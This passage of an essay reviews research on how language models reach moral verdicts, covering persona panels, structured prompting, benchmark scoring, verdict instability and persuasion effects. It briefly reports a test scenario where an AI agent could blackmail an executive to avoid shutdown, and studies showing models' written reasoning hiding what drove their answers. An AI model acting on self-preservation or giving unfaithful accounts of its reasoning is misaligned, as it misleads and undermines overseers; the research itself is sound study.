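All these correlations come from questions with accepted answers. To calculate the correlation between errors on the clinic's question, we would first have to decide which verdicts are errors. If five models all recommend the limited letter, they may be making the same mistake, or they may all be right. Models that share so many factual mistakes probably share moral ones too, but the exact figures above may not apply to moral questions.

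Todorov, Müller and colleagues came close to a moral version of the test in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. They used dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Five models from different developers voted privately on 1,000 such dilemmas and were unanimous on only 364, so mixing models produced real disagreement.

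The researchers then measured how far the models' preferences were from the human averages across nine attributes, such as age and number of people. The distance was 0.209 for the pooled private votes but 0.111 for the closest single model, Qwen. After the models debated, it rose to 0.315 and their preferences became nearly identical, so in this experiment debate removed the diversity that was the reason for mixing models. However, a greater distance from popular opinion doesn't always mean more error, because people in the original experiment tended to spare those of higher social status, and a model that ignored status would have scored worse.

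### Do personas bring diversity or stereotypes?

Even if personas share most of their factual errors, they might express different moral outlooks. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 131 Reddit conflicts that had evenly divided human readers. It gave four models 500 personas combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Each persona rated who was more to blame, from 1 (clearly the person who posted) to 5 (clearly the others).

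Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. However, on three of the four models, every group's average was below the neutral point of 3, so every group still leaned towards blaming the author. GPT-4o with no persona also did, averaging 2.86. Some pairs of individual personas did disagree, and the researchers had them debate each other.

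The human readers' neutral average shows that a panel drawn from many backgrounds can share a lean that human readers lack, though it doesn't prove that the models were wrong to blame the author. Adding a Brazilian student and a retired French engineer would make such a panel look more diverse without removing that lean.

In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) compared personas with the people they were meant to represent. They ran 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with seven pairs of opposed personas, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive. They calculated how much each of nine attributes affected each persona's choice of whom to save, then measured the distance between the two personas in each pair across these nine numbers.

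People's political views made little difference to these choices, less than their age and gender did. Among the models, politics made the largest difference. GPT-4o favoured people of higher social status when it had no persona, but reversed this preference when told to be progressive. Real progressives in the experiment, like every other human group, still favoured higher status on average.

Personas did not consistently bring the models closer to the matching people. GPT-4o's distance from the general public was 0.852 with no persona, while its distance from real progressives was 1.160 with the progressive persona. Eight of the 14 personas left GPT-4o further from the matching group than it was from the public with no persona. Thirteen of the 14 brought GPT-3.5 closer, although it had started further away than GPT-4o. All three models tested are old, and a newer one might imitate these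 groups better.

The likely explanation is that a short label such as "progressive" prompts the model to write what is distinctive about progressives, because people usually mention those traits when they use the word. They rarely mention the many opinions that progressives share with everyone else. A similar effect may explain why personas misrepresent social groups, as they did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

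These studies varied demographics and politics, not professions, but the same thing could happen with an occupational label. A model told to be a health lawyer may dwell on liability because that makes the advice sound like a lawyer's, while a real health lawyer might begin by saying that the patients obviously ought to know.

If so, simulated panels may exaggerate the differences between groups, as when GPT-4o's progressive persona rejected a preference that real progressives share with conservatives. They may also miss disagreement that cuts across those groups, as with the Reddit conflicts that divided human readers.

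## Does the procedure improve the verdict or only the written reasoning?

Suppose the model identifies every stakeholder at the clinic, writes three pages about them, and recommends sending a letter to the patients whose files may have been wrong. It might have made the same recommendation in two sentences if given only the question. The procedure is worth using if it improves some verdicts, or if the three pages are useful in themselves.

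### Four measures of success

Researchers have judged these procedures by four different measures, and each can improve while the verdict stays as bad as it was.

| Measure | Example | How it can improve without a better verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with crowd labels | Skin-in-the-Game's scores on Moral Scenarios | The model matches popular opinion, mistakes included |
| Richness of the trace | The parties counted in Narration-of-Thought | The model lists parties and then ignores them |
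| Consensus among agents | The 95.1% in the five-round debate | The agents give in to one another |
| Stability of the verdict | The same answer after someone rewords the question | The model makes the same mistake every time |

Agreement with human labels comes closest to measuring whether a verdict is right, because if almost everyone condemns an act, that is some evidence against it. Ordered questions did raise this agreement, though only by a few points on the stronger models. But the labels are most reliable where people agree, and those cases rarely need a panel. Popular opinion can also be badly wrong. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, so a model scored against public opinion that year would have done well by condemning such marriages.

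Inconsistent verdicts can reveal errors without an answer key. Suppose each case has exactly one right verdict, and a model changes its verdict in a share f of cases when the prompt is reworded without altering anything that matters. At least one of the two verdicts in each of those cases is wrong, so at least f/2 of the model's verdicts across both prompts are wrong. If the model changes its verdict in 24% of cases, for example, at least 12% of its verdicts are wrong. The share of changed verdicts doesn't set an upper limit on errors, because a model that recommends silence in every case never changes its verdict and could be wrong every time.

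The other two measures are weaker evidence that the verdict improves. A fuller trace removes one possible cause of error, since a party the model never considers can hardly affect its verdict. Consensus shows that a proposal satisfied the simulated parties, which matters only if they resemble the real ones and can resist a bad proposal.

### What a count rewards

Narration-of-Thought's main results are counts of parties and unknowns. Cooper and Velásquez had models do the counting and used no human raters. Their two main judges, both small models, counted the same number of parties in a trace only 56% of the time, although they broadly agreed on which traces named more (a weighted kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). In traces that an Anthropic model wrote with one version of the prompt, an Anthropic judge counted an average of 0.8 more parties than an xAI judge did.

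The automatic revision of the prompt used a similar count as its target. It tried to minimise this loss, averaged over a batch of traces:

loss = max(0, 4 − parties) + max(0, 2 − unknowns)

A trace that names one party and no uncertainties has a loss of 5. The loss reaches 0 at four parties and two uncertainties, so naming more does not lower it further. The original prompt already averaged a loss of 0.1, and the first rewrite brought it to 0. The optimising model nevertheless wrote prompts with higher targets. One requires at least five parties and at least three uncertainties for each course of action, and the other requires at least six parties and an uncertainty for each party.

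A model can meet such targets without judging any better. At the clinic, it could list "patients", "concerned patients", "the wider community" and "the healthcare system", then add that people's reactions are hard to predict and the long-term effects unclear. The loss would be zero, even though the model could have written the same entries about almost any clinic decision without reading the case. A trace that named only the patients whose files had lost an allergy note and the hospitals holding copies would score worse, though it might be far more useful.

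Requiring the model to state an uncertainty about every party also encourages padding. The manager may know exactly what the clerk wants because the clerk has told her, but the model must still list something as unknown. The optimised prompts do ask for specific stakes and for unknowns that could change the decision, but the count doesn't show whether the model complied.

Cooper and Velásquez also had a model turn each trace into a graph whose nodes are parties, actions and consequences. Graph complexity correlated with use of their prompt at 0.42, which they take as evidence that the prompt leads to richer causal reasoning. But the prompt asks for the parties and the consequences of each action, so we would expect a more complex graph even if the model listed them mechanically.

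Only one small test covered conduct that is plainly wrong. In two invented scenarios, an AI agent could blackmail an executive to stay in operation or pass confidential files to a competitor. Four models ran each scenario three times with the Narration-of-Thought prompt and three times with a plain step-by-step prompt, for 48 runs in all. No model took the harmful action with either prompt, so the procedure could not improve on plain step-by-step reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, every model wrote some Narration-of-Thought traces so long that they reached the length limit before stating a final refusal.

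### Scoring the reasoning against experts' criteria

Checking a trace for particular points is a more demanding test than counting. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising a person and some about an AI system acting on its own. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, or about 23 per dilemma. A second expert reviewed each set. The criteria fall into five groups:

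| Group | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 38.6% |
| Explaining how the considerations interact | 24.2% |
| Clarifying the available actions and their implications | 16.1% |
| Reasoning in a clear and systematic way | 13.1% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

Each criterion has a weight from +3, for a critically important point, to −3, for a critically damaging one. A trace scores 100 if it makes all the desirable points and none of the damaging ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. Suppose the clinic case had three criteria: noticing that the check missed patients who had left (+3), weighing worry against safety (+2), and advising the manager to mislead a regulator (−3). A trace that made the first point, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 3 points for the first and 3 for the third. That is 6 out of 8, for a score of 75.

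The model gpt-oss-120b decides whether a trace meets each criterion. Its decisions matched those of human experts fairly well, with an F1 score of 76 in its worst category. Part of the remaining gap is inevitable because the experts did not fully agree with each other (kappa of 0.75).

The researchers also tested what the score measures. Experts wrote weak, middling and strong traces for 30 dilemmas, and the scores separated the three levels. Other experts then wrote strong traces for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of strong traces averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers wanted this result because they chose dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. It also means that a high score gives almost no information about which conclusion to accept, since one excellent trace could recommend silence and another could recommend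 a letter to every patient.

Longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* reports a second score that divides the first by the average trace length in thousands of characters. A model that scores 60 in 2,000 characters drops to 30. The correction seems too strong, though, because a model that scored 20 in 200 characters, about two sentences, would rise to 100. A procedure that names six parties and works through the consequences for each would score poorly even if every sentence were useful.

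When the benchmark appeared, larger models did not reliably score higher, and results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict the scores. In a separate set of 150 cases testing whether models could reason within a given moral theory, they did better with Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's deontology than with some other theories.

Later results from Zhu and Lazar suggest that weighing considerations separates models better than listing them does. When models only had to list considerations, small ones covered nearly as many of the philosophers' points as leading ones. But when they wrote free-form analyses of the same 100 cases, four small models scored between 53 and 58, and three leading ones between 68 and 72. Zhu and Lazar argue that moral reasoning means organising considerations into a coherent analysis, not naming as many as possible. On that view, a prompt that mainly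 lengthens the list improves something even small models already do well.

Testing Narration-of-Thought on *MoReBench* would be more informative than counting parties again. If the prompt raised scores only on the criteria about identifying considerations, it would have improved only the list of considerations. If it also raised scores on how those considerations interact, we would have some reason to expect better judgement.

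### How often does rewording change the verdict?

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured the stability of models' moral judgements. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and had a model rewrite each one in 11 ways. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, judged the originals and the rewrites. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. They made 129,156 judgements on the rewrites alone.

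The rewrites were of three kinds. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story neutrally in the first or third person. Persuasion edits added a short cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the judgement. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. They compared it with a prompt that asked for the explanation first, one that moved the instructions into the system prompt, and one that contained only the post.

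| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% |
| Persuasion edits | 10.8% |
| Point-of-view edits | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

Verdicts also varied without any edits. Across three runs of the original post, the verdict varied in 4% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13% for DeepSeek. The surface edits therefore made no clear difference, but the point-of-view edits did. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in a neutral first person changed 21.3%.

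In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. The switch is defensible as a reaction to his attitude, but his actions were the same in both versions. Across the whole collection, 58% of the verdict changes under the content edits moved the narrator from blamed to not blamed, or the reverse.

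Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything else they varied, but their high figures for protocols need some caution because they tested protocols on a different mix of cases. In the full collection, 56% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. They made up only a quarter of the protocol sample, while half of it was verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, which changed most often. This must explain some of the difference between 12.4%, the average for all the content edits, and 22.8%, the figure for protocols.

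The 55% for the prompt without instructions is also hard to interpret, because a model had to sort free-form advice into the five verdicts, and two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on only 66% of them. Still, models blamed the narrator alone much less often without instructions (9% of cases, compared with 38% under the standard prompt) and mostly offered support and practical advice. A developer who asks for a verdict will get one even when the model would otherwise have avoided blaming anybody.

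### Labels on the options

A panel that votes usually chooses from a labelled list, and the labels can affect the vote. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, using driverless-car dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. They required one-word answers and tried 16 combinations of labels, order of the two options, punctuation and phrasing of the request.

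| Model | Answers changed when "Case 1/Case 2" became "(A)/(B)" | Answers changed when the options swapped places | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

When the options swapped places, Mistral mostly chose the same label, which meant saving different people. In an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, such habits looked like moral preferences. His program did not balance the options, so a model that always picked the first label would have spared the older group about three times as often as the younger one and seemed to value older people more.

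These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest was by far the most consistent. Oh and Demberg also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness, so some would have changed even if the prompt had not. When one option killed no one, the models usually chose it however the question was worded. This instability seems to arise mainly in real dilemmas, where people are most likely to want a panel.

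A simple precaution is to run each vote twice, the second time with the options in reverse order, and discard any vote that follows the label rather than the option. The clinic manager's three options have six possible orders, so a careful developer would run all six.

### Does more structure make the verdict more stable?

Neither study tested a list of stakeholders or a panel, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question. Cooper and Velásquez state that Narration-of-Thought lowers "decision entropy", meaning that repeated runs vary less in what they recommend, but they give no figures for it. The ethical matrix and the seven subtasks of Multi-expert Prompting might also make verdicts more consistent by having the model consider the same things each time. Alternatively, each extra step might add randomness and make verdicts vary more.

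The closest evidence gives little reason to think that the procedure improves the verdict. Asking models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, as the first view recommends, changed almost a quarter of the verdicts. The models also put all the blame on one side slightly less often (67% of verdicts, down from 71%). This may be an improvement, but there is no answer key to check it against. Across the three protocols with instructions, 35% of the unedited posts received more than one verdict.

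Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before they answer: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking. Between 17% and 23% of their verdicts changed. Traces in which a model rechecked its conclusion came mostly from unstable cases. When rechecking appeared under all three protocols, the verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never appeared. The most likely explanation is that difficult cases cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. Still, readers shouldn't take visible rechecking as a sign of a reliable answer.

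A steadier verdict can also come from a bias, as it did with the autocratic and avoidant personas in the simulated hospital department. A fair test would therefore need two sets of paired cases. In the first set, the cases in each pair would differ only in wording, so the verdict should stay the same. In the second, they would differ in a fact that matters, such as whether the clinic's check covered everyone, so the verdict should sometimes change. The second set is needed because a model that always recommends the limited letter would pass the first.

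Anyone using a model can at least find out how shaky a particular verdict is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 posts 15 times each and calculated the normalised entropy of the answers:

NE = −( p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅ ) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of runs that gave each of the five verdicts, and a verdict that never occurs adds zero. NE is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs are spread evenly across all five. If twelve runs give one verdict and three give another, NE is about 0.31. Depending on the model, the estimated chance that an edit would change the verdict was 15% to 25% at an NE of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. If the manager runs her question 15 times and gets the limited letter in nine, small details of her wording may be determining the verdict.

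### Does the trace show why the model reached its verdict?

A model's written reasoning can be sensible and still have little to do with what produced its answer. The clearest evidence comes from questions with known answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and defended wrong answers on other grounds. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time.

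Written moral reasoning probably has the same weakness. If an option's label, such as "(B)", sways a simulated ethicist's vote, the ethicist's statement will still discuss autonomy and harm rather than the label, because training texts typically defend moral views with reasons of that kind.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and call the explanations in their study "verdict-conditioned rationalizations". Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on verdicts. They found that explanations became more confident when the story was in the third person, but by less than one additional confident word, net of hedges, per thousand words. They also report that the moral vocabulary of the explanations shifted when the protocol changed. But the protocol also changed many of the verdicts, and a different verdict should come with different reasons. Verdicts also changed when the explanation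 came first, which suggests that the written reasoning has some influence on the verdict, at least when the model writes it before deciding.

The manager could test a single trace by changing the facts it relies on. Suppose the model recommends a letter and gives as its main reason that the check did not cover patients who had left. She could run the question again with a check that covered everyone. If the model still recommends the same letter with the same confidence, either another reason was sufficient or the stated one played no part. Several such changes would show which facts the verdict depends on, whether or not they appear in the trace.

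### The effect on people who read the verdict

Persuasive written reasoning can do harm if the verdict is wrong. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far conversations with a model can move people's moral views. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another from overall welfare. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

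The dilemmas let the researchers estimate two inclinations separately. In ten of them, a harmful act has the best overall outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the act brings too little benefit to justify it, and both theories reject it. In the usual form of this method, with C and I as the shares of harmful acts that a person rejects in the agreeing and conflicting dilemmas, the estimates are:

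- Utilitarian inclination: U = C − I
- Deontological inclination: D = I / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreeing dilemmas and five of the ten conflicting ones has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73.

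Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had deeply internalised the arguments. They may have, but everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas at all three stages, so some participants could have remembered what the chatbot argued about each one. New dilemmas at the last stage would have settled this.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 policies that the chatbots were not programmed to discuss, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and limits on gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot again strengthened deontological inclinations, which predicted less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The welfare-based chatbot had no such indirect effect. These results are statistical estimates of one route of influence, not simple differences in support between the groups, but they suggest that advice on one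 moral question can affect a person's answers to others.

Each participant talked to a single chatbot, so the experiments do not show whether a panel would be more persuasive. It could well be, because people rightly give extra weight to an opinion that several independent advisers share, and a report that a bioethicist, a health lawyer and a patient advocate all favour the letter appears to describe such agreement. If one model produced all three opinions, however, their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion.

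Researchers could measure the effect with a simple experiment that shows people the same verdicts and reasons under two descriptions, one naming three experts and the other stating that one model had answered three times. Some of the verdicts should rest on an error that a careful reader could find. If the first description made people more likely to accept those verdicts, the format would be misleading them. Until someone has tested this, it seems wise to use the second description by default and to have the manager write down her own view before she reads the panel's.

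### When an inspectable trace is worth having anyway

Defenders of these procedures can reply that the written reasoning has value even if the verdict is no better than a quick answer. Cooper and Velásquez recommend theirs as "an auditability and interpretability tool, not a safety guarantee". They argue that a person who can see the parties, consequences and doubts behind a recommendation can challenge it.

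The written reasoning is useful when the reader treats it as a checklist. If the model writes that a clinic's check did not cover patients who had left, the clinic's manager can confirm this from the records. That fact should influence her verdict whether or not it influenced the model's, and even if the model's verdict was not sensible. A missing party is also easier to notice in a labelled list than in a paragraph of advice, and a colleague can mark the line she disputes.

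The reply fails when the reader uses the trace as an explanation. Suppose a regional health authority wants to know whether the model gives less weight to patients who don't speak the local language. The model might mention these patients respectfully in every trace, yet consistently make recommendations that leave them with a letter they can't read. To find out, the authority would have to compare recommendations across matched cases that differ only in the patients' language.

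A trace is also useful only if its reader has time and some knowledge of the case. Narration-of-Thought's outputs were five to seven times longer than ordinary ones on most models. A manager facing one difficult decision can read that much and follow up with a few phone calls. Staff at a hospital group that sends hundreds of such questions a week through the same prompt will probably read only the last paragraph of each output.
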